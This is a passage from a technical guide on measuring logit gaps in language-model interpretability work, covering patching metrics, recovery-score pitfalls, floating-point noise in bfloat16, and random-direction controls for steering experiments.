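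*Forbidden Facts* also interprets log-odds in Bayesian terms, where independent pieces of evidence add up. The researchers tested how well this held by patching model components separately and together. The sum of the separate effects was close to the joint effect for small numbers of components, but smaller than the joint effect for larger numbers.

These arguments are convincing for studying how a model works, but weaker for studying what it believes. The difference between 99% and 99.9999% reflects only how improbable the other tokens are, and Holtzman and colleagues' point about poor calibration applies to exactly those tokens. Someone who wants to know how the model will answer loses little by ignoring that difference.

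### Experiments in which the metric mattered

Heimersheim and Nanda plot several metrics for one patching experiment, in which GPT-2 medium has to name the city where the Eiffel Tower is. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit overtakes those of the last competing answers, but the rank doesn't reflect the other changes. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produces a jump in probability. After that, both the probability and the log probability level off. Someone looking for the layer where the answer emerges could pick layer 15 based on the rank curve or layer 17 based on the probability curve.

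Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared metrics more systematically. Earlier work had suggested that GPT-2 XL retrieves a fact mainly while processing the last token of the subject's name. To test this, they corrupted the subject of the prompt and then, at each token position, restored the feed-forward layers' outputs from the clean run, five adjacent layers at a time. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

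| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject, such as the Colosseum | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, both metrics rank the last token first, but its lead is large under probability and small under the logit difference. With random noise, the two metrics rank the tokens differently. The $p(1-p)$ factor probably explains part of this, because it gives extra weight to any patch that brings the right answer's probability close to 50%. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and advise against probability.

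Part of their reason is that probability cannot fall below zero, so a probability metric can miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that do this in the name task. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. Restoring one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they would have missed that head using this metric alone. When they replaced all the names in the prompt, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they could detect both heads with the logit difference but neither with probability.

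Probability also has a ceiling, which Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran into in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, a study of how far models depend on their written reasoning. Four open-weight models reasoned step by step, then answered multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The researchers damaged the reasoning, for example by replacing one word with its opposite, and measured how much support the original answer lost. Before the damage, the original answer's median probability was 1.00, to two decimals. When an answer flipped, its probability usually fell by close to 1 whatever the damage, but the drop in log-probability still differed between kinds of damage.

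The two continuous measures ranked individual answers almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00, but for the one-word mistakes their correlation with flips was only 0.48, because most drops left the answer unchanged. The choice of measure also affected the paper's main comparison. Resck and colleagues claim that models rely more on their reasoning in languages with less training text, and that this trend is stronger for questions of knowledge than for mathematics and logic. The difference between the two types of question was statistically significant for three of the four kinds of damage when measured by log-probability, but for only two when measured by probability or by flips.

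Log-probability, their preferred measure, is not ideal for such confident answers either. If the gap between an answer and its only serious rival falls from 8 to 2, the answer's log-probability falls by just 0.13. If the gap falls by another 6, to −4, the log-probability falls by 3.9. An average of changes in log-probability therefore mostly reflects the answers that flipped or nearly did, whereas an average of changes in the gap would count both falls equally.

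The metrics sometimes agree. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering makes models refuse or accept requests, compares the logit difference between two tokens with a measure based on whole output distributions. The two measures gave only marginally different results.

### Which logit moved

In the example that opened this section, the log-probability of "Yes" fell by 0.61 and that of "No" fell by 1.39, so the gap rose by 0.78 even though both answers became less likely. "The intervention strengthened the belief" would be a misleading summary, because the model mostly stopped giving either answer.

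Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about patches that merely damage the model applies especially to corrupted runs, which usually start with a high probability on the wrong answer. If the logit gap between "Paris" and "Rome" is −4 in the corrupted run and a damaging patch halves it to −2, the plot shows a gain of 2 for "Paris", even though the patch carried over no information about the right answer.

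Looking at the two raw logits separately helps only partly, because a raw logit has no fixed zero. In the models they tested on multiple-choice questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the last layer raised the logits of all tokens, an increase that had no effect on the probabilities. They also found that the feed-forward layers of Olmo 7B Instruct raised the logits of all the answer letters together, while attention widened the differences between them. Judging by the right letter's logit alone, the feed-forward layers would have seemed to favor the right answer.

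Each logit therefore needs a reference point. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the average change over all four options, because a component can help the correct option by lowering the others. This is a good way to credit both raising the correct logit and lowering the others, but it can't separate the two effects. With two answers, measuring "Yes" against the average of "Yes" and "No" gives exactly half the gap. To see which answer moved, the researcher needs a reference that includes other tokens, such as the average logit over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability also works, because it measures each logit against the logarithm of the softmax denominator. However, when an answer has most of the probability, its own logit dominates that reference.

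### Recovery scores blow up at near ties

Patching papers often divide the shift by the difference between two baseline gaps. In Zhang and Nanda's version, the score is

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the gap, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean gap. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this kind of normalisation as standard, and there are many variants. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers instead of writing them, divides by the original difference in score between a preferred and a dispreferred answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the effect of steering by the gain from a reference patch.

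Dividing by the difference between the clean and corrupted gaps puts items with different baselines on a common scale, but the scores become misleading when the two gaps are almost equal. Suppose 19 items have a clean gap of +4 and a corrupted gap of −4, a twentieth has gaps of +0.15 and +0.05, and a patch raises every corrupted gap by 0.4. The score is 0.4/8, or 5%, on each of the first 19 items and 0.4/0.1, or 400%, on the twentieth. The average is about 25%, and four-fifths of it comes from the twentieth item, even though the patch changed its gap by the same amount as the others. If numerical noise, the subject of the next section, changed that item's clean gap from +0.15 to −0.05, its score would become −400% and the average about −15%.

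The simplest remedy is to divide the total shift by the total baseline difference. In the example, this gives 8/152.1, or 5.3%. The researcher can also exclude items whose baseline difference is below a minimum, provided they set that minimum in advance and report how many items it removed. The result then applies, however, only to items where the two prompts clearly differ.

A score above 1 can also have a legitimate cause. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a circuit can recover more than the full model's logit difference, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this may happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. The raw gaps show which explanation applies. They also help in interpreting moderate scores. With a clean gap of +4, the damaged model whose gap went from −4 to −2 would score 25%, even though it still favors the wrong answer.

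### When every gap shrinks together

A model normalises the hidden state before multiplying it by the output matrix. In GPT-2, this final normalisation subtracts the mean of the hidden state's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Anything that increases the standard deviation without favouring particular tokens shrinks all the gaps between logits. If the standard deviation doubles, a gap of 3 becomes 1.5 (ignoring the learned offset), and the two-way probability falls from 95.3% to 81.8%, while the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The smaller gap then reflects lower confidence about every possible next token, rather than a change in one particular belief.

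Some neurons do this as part of the model's normal operation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits, because they write to directions in the hidden state that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. They still increase the size of the hidden state, so the normalisation divides the whole state by a larger number.

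The researchers tested this explanation in GPT-2 small by fixing each neuron at its average value, once letting the normalisation's divisor change in response and once holding it constant. Holding the divisor constant removed a substantial part, and in some cases most, of the effect that each of the six selected entropy neurons had on the model's prediction error. It made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also found entropy neurons in several other model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

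When a passage repeats, a model can predict the next token with great confidence, and one entropy neuron in GPT-2 small becomes more active. Capping that neuron's activation at its earlier average reduced the output's entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, by as much as 70%. A steering vector could plausibly cause similar rescaling as a side effect, since adding a large vector usually makes the hidden state larger.

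Rescaling the logits shrinks large gaps a lot, hardly moves near ties, and flips no answers. If the factor is similar across items, plotting the gap after the intervention against the baseline gap gives a line through zero with a slope below 1. An intervention that favors "No" by a fixed amount instead gives a line with a slope of 1, shifted downwards. The factor can vary between items, but within one run it is the same for every pair of tokens, so researchers can also check whether the gaps between unrelated tokens shrink in the same proportion.

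The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which can change the ranking by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency in text. If one answer word is ten times as common as the other, adding 0.1 times the natural log of frequency to every logit moves the gap by 0.23 towards the common word, which is enough to reverse a near tie. Stolfo and colleagues also found that when Pythia 410M was less certain, its output tended to be closer to token frequencies. An intervention that makes a model less certain might therefore shift the gap slightly towards the more common answer word, regardless of the question.

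### Gaps read at middle layers

Researchers sometimes compute the gap before the last layer by applying the final normalisation and the output matrix to an earlier hidden state. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives a gap for every layer. The resulting curve may not show how the model reaches an answer, because the later layers have yet to process each earlier hidden state, which may not yet express the answer in terms of output tokens.

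Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the lens with activation patching in Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They replaced the hidden state after layer 24 with one from a run in which the right answer had a different letter. This changed the letter the model chose. But the lens showed the largest increases for the chosen letter later, at layers 26 and 29. The model's state at layer 24 already determined the answer, so a small gap at that layer would have been poor evidence that the model was undecided.

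A middle-layer gap can also be large for reasons unrelated to the answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed a fairly strong preference for "A" at layer 20, and Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest this may be because the token is common. The late switch from A, B, C and D to the prompt's own labels, described in the previous section, came at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen, so a gap between "Q" and "Z" measured before those layers is weak evidence about the answer. The layer-by-layer gaps that Churina and colleagues calculated after training models on false claims call for the same caution, although the values given earlier come from late layers. If the gap changes at some layer, that is a reason to try patching there, which can show whether the hidden state at that layer affects the answer.

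### What to report

Besides the gap and the answer mass, a paper should report the change in each answer's logit relative to a stated reference, and the probabilities before and after. This takes almost no extra work, because the two logits and the logarithm of the softmax denominator from each run are enough to recompute the gap, both probabilities and the answer mass. The average logit and the top token are worth saving too.

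The logit gap is the best choice for the main statistical analysis because it does not compress effects at the extremes. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when metrics disagree. Probabilities show whether a shift would make a practical difference to the output. Papers should report flips when the question is which answer the model will give, and should include the distribution of baseline gaps so that readers can see how many of the flipped items were near ties at baseline.

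## Measuring numerical noise in near-tied logits

The same model can give two different logit gaps for the same prompt, even when nothing in the calculation is random. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the resulting rounding errors depend on how the software and hardware organise the arithmetic. This numerical noise hardly matters for a gap of 4, but it can easily reverse a gap of 0.1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models.

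### Where the noise comes from

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. The format keeps 8 significant bits, so just above 1 it can store only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that spacing, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. In float32, which keeps 24 significant bits, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, though not for every set.

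Each logit depends on many sums with hundreds or thousands of terms. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, adds them up in parallel and combines the results. The software chooses the split based on the sizes of the matrices, so anything that changes those sizes can change the last digits of a logit. Running a prompt in a batch with others changes them, as does padding it to a fixed length with filler tokens or processing several tokens per pass instead of one. Cached intermediate values for earlier tokens also carry rounding errors from the pass that computed them. The order of addition may also differ between types of GPU, or when a model runs on four GPUs instead of two. Together, these choices make up the execution path.

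Rerunning an identical experiment usually doesn't reveal numerical noise. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) points out that a GPU program gives exactly the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same configuration. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated runs in one number format were identical whether or not PyTorch's setting for deterministic algorithms was on. Yet between 49% and 100% of the outputs, depending on the model and task, differed between bfloat16 and float16, another 16-bit format. Getting exactly the same logits twice therefore shows that the execution path is repeatable, but not how much the logits would change on another path.

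### The bfloat16 grid

The distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers doubles at each power of two. It is 0.0625 between 8 and 16, 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 0.25 between 32 and 64. The top logits of many models fall between 16 and 32, where the gap between two logits can only be a multiple of 0.125. The two-way probability of a near-tied pair can then be 50%, 53.1%, 56.2% or 59.3%, but nothing in between.

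Suppose the exact logits of "Yes" and "No" are 20.07 and 20.02. The model stores them as 20.125 and 20, so the gap of 0.05 becomes 0.125. If both logits were 0.02 lower, they would both round to 20 and the gap would be zero. Converting the stored logits to float32 afterwards doesn't recover the lost digits.

Yuan and colleagues report token probabilities from two runs that diverged, and the logit gaps they imply fall on the number format's grid. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The logarithm of the first ratio is 0.125, exactly one step, and the second pair is tied apart from rounding in the printed percentages. The six-point lead in the first run was therefore the smallest nonzero lead the format could represent for logits of that size.

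Exact ties are therefore common among close pairs, and the software breaks them by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token with the smaller number in the vocabulary. With this rule, the model's answer to a tied yes/no question depends on which answer's token has the smaller number. In one of Du and colleagues' experiments, with the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, 59 outputs differed between formats, and 30 of them diverged at an exact tie.

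### How often noise reverses a gap

Let $g$ be the gap between "Yes" and "No" on one path, with "Yes" ahead, and let $e_Y$ and $e_N$ be the changes in the two logits on another path. The new gap is $g + e_Y - e_N$, so the sign reverses when

$$e_N - e_Y > g$$

Only the difference between the errors in the two logits matters. Du and colleagues prove the equivalent condition for a whole vocabulary, without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed.

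To get a probability, Yashwanth assumes that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Variances of independent errors add, so $e_N - e_Y$ has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The probability that it exceeds $g$ is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a gap of 0.1 is 1.41 standard deviations from zero and flips about 8% of the time. A gap of 0.3 is 4.24 standard deviations from zero and flips about once in 90,000 times.

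If the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference becomes $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the formula becomes

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-g}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

Errors that move both logits in the same direction largely cancel, while errors that push them apart make flips more likely. For $\sigma = 0.05$:

| Gap | Correlation −0.5 | Independent errors | Correlation +0.5 |
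|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 8% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Yashwanth tested the version of the formula that assumes independent errors by multiplying random vectors and matrices, once singly and once in a batch of 16. The formula predicted that a different one of the 1,024 outputs would become the largest in 1.36% of trials in bfloat16 and 0.17% in float16, but this never happened in 10,000 trials. Yashwanth attributes the discrepancy to correlated errors, because the off-diagonal entries of the estimated covariance matrix made up 9% of its total in bfloat16 and 47% in float16.

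It is doubtful that correlated noise explains the failed prediction. With 10,000 trials and 1,024 outputs, sampling error alone would produce an off-diagonal share of nearly 90% even if the noise were independent and normal, so shares of 9% and 47% don't demonstrate correlation. A simpler explanation may be that nearly all the predicted flips came from exact ties, for which the formula always gives a 50% chance of a flip. That would explain why the two predictions differ by a factor of eight, which is also the ratio between the two formats' steps, while the measured noise differs by a factor of only 2.2. If rounding leaves most outputs unchanged, a tie usually remains a tie and the software breaks it the same way both times, so the predicted flip doesn't occur.

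Measurements on a real model support the idea that many errors are exactly zero. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the gap between the top two tokens when a prompt ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the gaps didn't change, and the rest moved by whole steps. The normal formula therefore describes only roughly how quickly the risk falls as the gap grows, and it works poorly at a tie. Measuring the change in the gap itself is better because it accounts for any correlation between the two logits' errors. If $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of that change, the formula is $\Phi(-g/\sigma_g)$, without the $\sqrt{2}$.

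### How large the noise is in real models

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the noise in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, at 32,640 positions in ordinary text. As a control, they ran every prompt alone a second time, and the results did not change.

| Format | Significant bits | Standard deviation of the change in the gap | 99.9th percentile of its size | Changes in the top token |
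|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.0105 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

The noise in bfloat16 is eight times that in float16, as expected from its three fewer bits of precision. If the errors in the two logits were independent, a standard deviation of 0.084 for the gap would mean about 0.06 for each logit, so the 0.05 in the worked example is realistic. Du and colleagues estimated only 0.026 per logit when they compared bfloat16 with float16 in TinyLlama, which is one reason not to reuse a value measured on another model.

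In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) studied how numerical noise affects a model's written answers. They ran Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16 on a single GPU and generated up to 128 tokens per prompt, always choosing the top-scoring token. Their reference method processed one prompt at a time and generated one token per pass. Repeating it on 60 prompts reproduced all 60 outputs exactly. But on 150 prompts, padding changed 68% of the outputs, and running four prompts together changed 69%. Checking four guessed tokens in one pass, a common way to speed up generation, changed 60%.

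These percentages are high because a single changed token is enough to make two outputs differ. At each position, switching between the compared paths changed the top token in only about 7 to 9 cases per 1,000. If the chance is 8 in 1,000 per token, the chance of at least one change in 128 tokens is 64%. Most of the changes affected wording rather than content. Among 192 pairs of differing answers to multiple-choice questions where both answers named an option, only 2 pairs named different options.

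All 296 first divergences between outputs occurred where the top two logits on the reference path were within 0.375 of each other, and all but one where they were within 0.25. Exact ties accounted for 39% of these divergences but only 1.5% of all positions. The number of near ties also seems to explain why outputs changed more often on some prompts. Checking four tokens at a time changed 41% of answers to school mathematics problems and 81% of answers to easy science questions, where gaps of 0.25 or less were almost twice as common.

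Khan and Kumar R then separated two sources of noise, the shape of the current pass and the contents of the cache. The top token changed at 40 of 5,253 positions when a wider pass read the reference cache, and at 42 when a one-token pass read a cache written by wider passes. Reproducing a gap can therefore require matching the passes that wrote the cache as well as the pass that processes the final token.

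None of these bfloat16 paths is the correct one. The top token differed from that of the same model in float32 at 34 of 5,380 positions for the one-token reference and at 24 for the four-token path. The reference is useful because it is repeatable, but it isn't more accurate.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., January 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. It tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of GPU, all in bfloat16. Each model answered exam questions batched with other randomly selected questions, with 50 runs per setting. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range, so the difference comes from the $p(1-p)$ rule and doesn't mean that the model computes confident answers more accurately.

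The variation was similar across the models and GPUs, and across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might estimate the effect of noise from a single run by counting how many probabilities lie in the sensitive range. This seems reasonable for finding near ties, as long as someone has measured the noise on a comparable set-up.

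The studies' results on batch size differ. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64, and identical results for 16, 32 and 64. The groups used different software, hardware and comparisons, so all three results may be right for their own set-ups, but they don't support a general rule such as "use small batches".

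The noise can disappear at certain prompt lengths and batch sizes. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests of an instruction-tuned version of their model, no gaps changed for 512-token prompts at any batch size. For 384-token prompts, about 54% of the gaps changed in batches of 8 or 16, but none changed in batches of 32. Someone who tested only 512-token prompts would wrongly conclude that their set-up had no noise.

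### A fairness audit that depends on a logit gap

Zhang and Chu's *Same Model, Different People* (2026) is the closest match to a yes/no experiment because they measured the gap between two answer words. Their subject was fairness audits, which check whether a model's decisions favor some groups of people over others. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct written records about people's income, employment, mortgage applications or hospital stays, with a question that named two possible labels. They took the difference between the logits of the labels' first tokens and counted the decision as positive if the difference reached a fixed threshold. They then changed only how the computer ran the model and compared 204,204 decisions with those from 64-bit arithmetic.

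Strict float32 changed no decisions on any of three GPUs. TF32, a faster mode on NVIDIA GPUs that rounds the inputs of matrix products to 11 significant bits, changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. Only about 22 decisions changed on both, so the hardware partly determined which people were affected. Bfloat16 changed 586 decisions in one software library and 448 in another. FP8, an 8-bit format that also rounds the model's weights, changed 3,654.

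The TF32 flips were all near ties, with gaps no more than 0.082 from the threshold. Decisions exactly at the threshold did not affect any of the audit's conclusions. FP8, however, reversed decisions as far as 8.4 from the threshold, and no reasonable margin around zero would protect against changes that large.

FP8 can also shift the average. Zhang and Chu ran a second model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2, on 20,000 employment records. The model classified 44.7% of the people as employed in strict float32 and 54.4% in FP8, and most of the rise came from the number format rather than the accompanying change of software. The difference between the rates for men and women fell from 0.057 to 0.042, below the audit's limit of 0.05, so the model passed a test that it had failed in float32. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that both versions classified the same number of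 people as employed, the FP8 difference was 0.054 and the model failed again. The lower figure therefore came mainly from the FP8 version classifying more people as employed overall, and is not evidence that FP8 made the model fairer.

In an experiment on beliefs, it is best to treat a quantised model, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits, as a different model from the original. Researchers can study its beliefs, but they shouldn't measure a baseline in float32 and the effect of an intervention in FP8.

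### Keeping the noise out of a comparison

The baseline and the intervention must use the same execution path, but the code for an intervention often changes more than the activations. A researcher might measure the baseline gaps in one large batch and then steer the prompts one at a time, or switch off the cache so that the steering code can reach every token. If the intervention adds text to the prompt, the length also changes, and perhaps the padding. Researchers can check the paths by running the intervention code at strength zero, or by patching in the activations that were already there. If the gaps differ at all from the baseline, the two runs use different paths.

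Using the same path removes the difference between paths, but it doesn't make the rounding errors cancel, because even a small steering vector changes the numbers that later layers round, and some will round the other way. This alone could shift a single item by one grid step in bfloat16.

Averaging over many items greatly reduces numerical noise. If the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.084 per item, it contributes only about 0.004 to the standard error of an average over 500 items ($0.084/\sqrt{500}$). A shift of 0.1 could therefore easily be noise on a single item, but it is far too large to be rounding if it is the average over all 500. Sampling error across items is usually larger than rounding error and needs a separate test.

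Flip counts don't benefit in this way, because reversals in opposite directions both add to the count. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and 200 items with a gap of 0.1, independent noise would flip about 16 of them without any intervention. Du and colleagues found that changing from bfloat16 to float16 altered whether Qwen2.5-3B solved a mathematics problem for 19 prompts out of 100. Overall accuracy only moved from 27% to 28%, because 9 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Since rounding caused these 19 changes, it would be a mistake to cite a few of them as evidence of an intervention's effect.

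The averaging argument fails if errors lean in one direction, and FP8 isn't the only possible cause of this. Zhang and Chu also tested a small neural network on an Apple GPU whose default mode cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. All 31 employment decisions that this mode changed went the same way. Averaging more items gives a more precise estimate of such an error but doesn't reduce it.

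Float32 avoids most of these problems and is often practical for yes/no experiments, because they need only one token per prompt. Zhang and Chu put the cost of strict float32 for their 4-billion-parameter model at about $42 per million decisions. Strict float32 took 7.6 times as much GPU time as bfloat16 on the same GPU, a difference that matters far more when generating long texts. TF32 settings need checking because some software libraries turn TF32 on by default, and a program can report that its numbers are float32 while multiplying them less precisely.

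When full float32 needs too much memory, an alternative is to store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to float32 one layer at a time for the calculation. Yuan and colleagues found that this used 34% less memory. Across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, fewer than 3.4% of a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems diverged with this method, compared with 2.2% in full float32 and more than 90% in bfloat16.

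Recomputing only the last matrix multiplication in float32 takes even less compute and rounds the logits less coarsely, but it doesn't remove errors already in the hidden state. When Du and colleagues did this for near ties, agreement between bfloat16 and float16 outputs rose from 41% to 63% on mathematics problems, but the benefit vanished for batches of eight or more.

### Measuring the noise and setting a margin

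1. Write down the execution path before measuring any intervention. This includes the number format of the weights and of the calculation, the GPU type and number, the software versions, the attention implementation, the batch size, the padding and the use of a cache. Zhang and Chu recommend declaring in advance all the settings for which a result should hold, scoring everything at least twice under each, and reporting the range.
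2. Run the baseline twice in exactly the same way. The logits should match to the last digit. If they don't, the software is varying the path by itself, as it did when a third bfloat16 run of Zhang and Chu's larger model changed 4 decisions, and more repeats are necessary.
3. Run the same prompts on other paths that should make no difference. Change the batch size, the neighbouring prompts and the padding, and include several prompt lengths in case one of them hides the noise. Use the same answer tokens each time, and save the raw logits.
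4. Calculate the change in the gap for every item. Report its mean, its standard deviation, the share of items with no change, and the 99th percentile of its absolute size. A mean clearly different from zero suggests a bias that averaging won't remove.
5. Use that percentile as the margin. If the gap lies within the margin on either side of zero, report the item as a near tie and give no sign. A margin of 0.375, for example, covers two-way probabilities from 40.7% to 59.3%. In bfloat16, the margin should never be less than one grid step. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty double their 99.9th percentile, reasoning that one logit might fall by that amount while the other rises by it. But they measured the noise in the gap, which already includes both movements, so doubling only adds caution.
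6. Test the margin on prompts that played no part in setting it. Khan and Kumar R set a similar limit of 0.375 from 42 prompts. On 138 others, the noise exceeded it at 0.6% of positions, and all 309 changes in the top token occurred at gaps within it. High percentiles need many measurements, and their 42 prompts supplied more than 5,000 positions. With only 100 items, the 99th percentile is little more than the largest value observed.
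7. Apply the margin to shifts as well. On a single item, a shift smaller than the margin is not evidence that the intervention did anything. When reporting flips, count separately those in which the gap was outside the margin both before and after.
8. If possible, recompute the near ties in strict float32, with and without the intervention. This usually gives a reproducible sign, but a float32 gap of 0.02 can still reverse with another wording or token list, so the item remains a near tie.

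## Comparing an intervention with matched controls

A shift larger than the numerical noise shows that an intervention changed the model's computation, but not that the intended concept caused the shift, because a large enough push in almost any direction can move a gap. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* when steering models that were writing stories. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event would change the relationships between characters. At every step, they added the probe's direction to the hidden state to get more of these "social" events, or subtracted it to get fewer.

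In a pilot with Google's Gemma 4 31B, subtracting the direction at one of the higher strengths lowered the share of social events by 13.9 percentage points, as intended. But adding it also lowered the share, by 11.7 points. The model that annotated the stories flagged 29 of 30 as degenerate after subtraction and 22 of 30 after addition. Someone who tested only subtraction would have reported a success, even though the vector had mostly destroyed the model's ability to tell a story.

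The usual safeguard is to repeat the experiment with other vectors that share some properties of the steering vector but not its intended meaning. If they move the gap just as far, the concept isn't needed to explain the shift. (Control questions, which keep the vector and change the question, belong to the case study in the next section.)

### Random directions of the same length

The simplest control is a random vector scaled to the length of the steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so the two share little besides length. If random vectors barely change the logit gap, length alone can't explain the shift that the steering vector causes.

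Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used this control and two others on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj steered the models with contrastive activation addition, the subtraction of averages described in the first section, applied to paired answers that do and don't show a behavior such as flattering the user. Over 109 combinations of model, behavior and strength, steering raised the two-way probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). On an item that starts near a tie, this takes a shift of about 0.5 nats in the logit gap. The average effect of each kind of control was between −0.011 and 0.014 in every model.

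The average effect of random directions can be near zero even when each one changes the gap. A direction and its exact opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so if one raises the gap by 0.5 and the other lowers it by 0.5, they cancel. The spread of the individual effects is therefore more informative than their average. In 105 of the 109 combinations, the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions' effects.

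An average far from zero, however, means many directions share an effect. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and measured the gap between two answers. Their vector raised the gap by 4.23 nats on average, but 320 random directions also raised it, by an average of 1.12 nats. General disturbance might therefore account for about a quarter of the shift.

Steering with the opposite vector is an easy way to check. In the same experiment, it changed the gap by −3.90. As with swapped answer options, half the difference between the two results, 4.07, depends on the vector's sign, and their average, 0.17, doesn't. If the two parts simply add, general disturbance explains very little of this shift. The Gemma pilot would have failed this check, because the vector and its opposite moved the outcome in the same direction.

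### Why one random vector is not enough

Jung and colleagues ran their main experiment on OLMo 3.1 32B, which the probe direction steered both ways. They compared the probe direction with one fixed random direction, using 100 stories per condition. At the two highest strengths, the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence intervals 1.9 to 11.2 and 2.7 to 12.9). This experiment measured the content of stories, but the same problem applies to logit gaps.

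The probe direction had much larger effects than the random vector, so the random vector's result doesn't overturn the finding, but it does make the size of the effect uncertain. At the lower of those two strengths, adding the probe direction changed the share of social events by +17.1 points compared with no steering, and subtracting it changed the share by −24.4. Compared with the random vector, the effects were +23.7 and −17.8. The second comparison is better if most random directions lower the share, and worse if this one just happened to. We can't tell which is true from one random direction. Testing more stories would narrow the interval around the random vector's effect of −6.6 points, but it wouldn't show what effects other random directions have. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a single random direction is a limited control.

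With many random directions, a researcher can place the observed shift within a null distribution, which is the range of shifts to expect if the steering vector were just another draw. Each null direction contributes one number, its mean shift over the same items. If $k$ of $B$ null directions shift the gap at least as far as the steering vector in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is

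$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

The extra 1 counts the steering vector itself. If the steering vector were one more draw from the same distribution as the random vectors, each of the $B+1$ possible ranks would be equally likely. Suppose the steering vector lowers the mean gap by 0.30 and 2 of 20 random vectors lower it by at least as much. Then $p$ is 3/21, or 0.14, which is no reason to believe the concept mattered.

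The formula also sets a floor on the p-value, because $k$ can't be less than zero. The last column below gives this floor after correcting for testing against three kinds of control, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three.

| Null directions of each kind | Smallest p-value | Smallest after correcting for three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
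| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |

Luo and colleagues ran into this floor with a threshold of 0.01 for the corrected p-value. Their first run used 100 directions per kind, too few to reach the threshold whatever the vector's effect, so they increased the number to 320.

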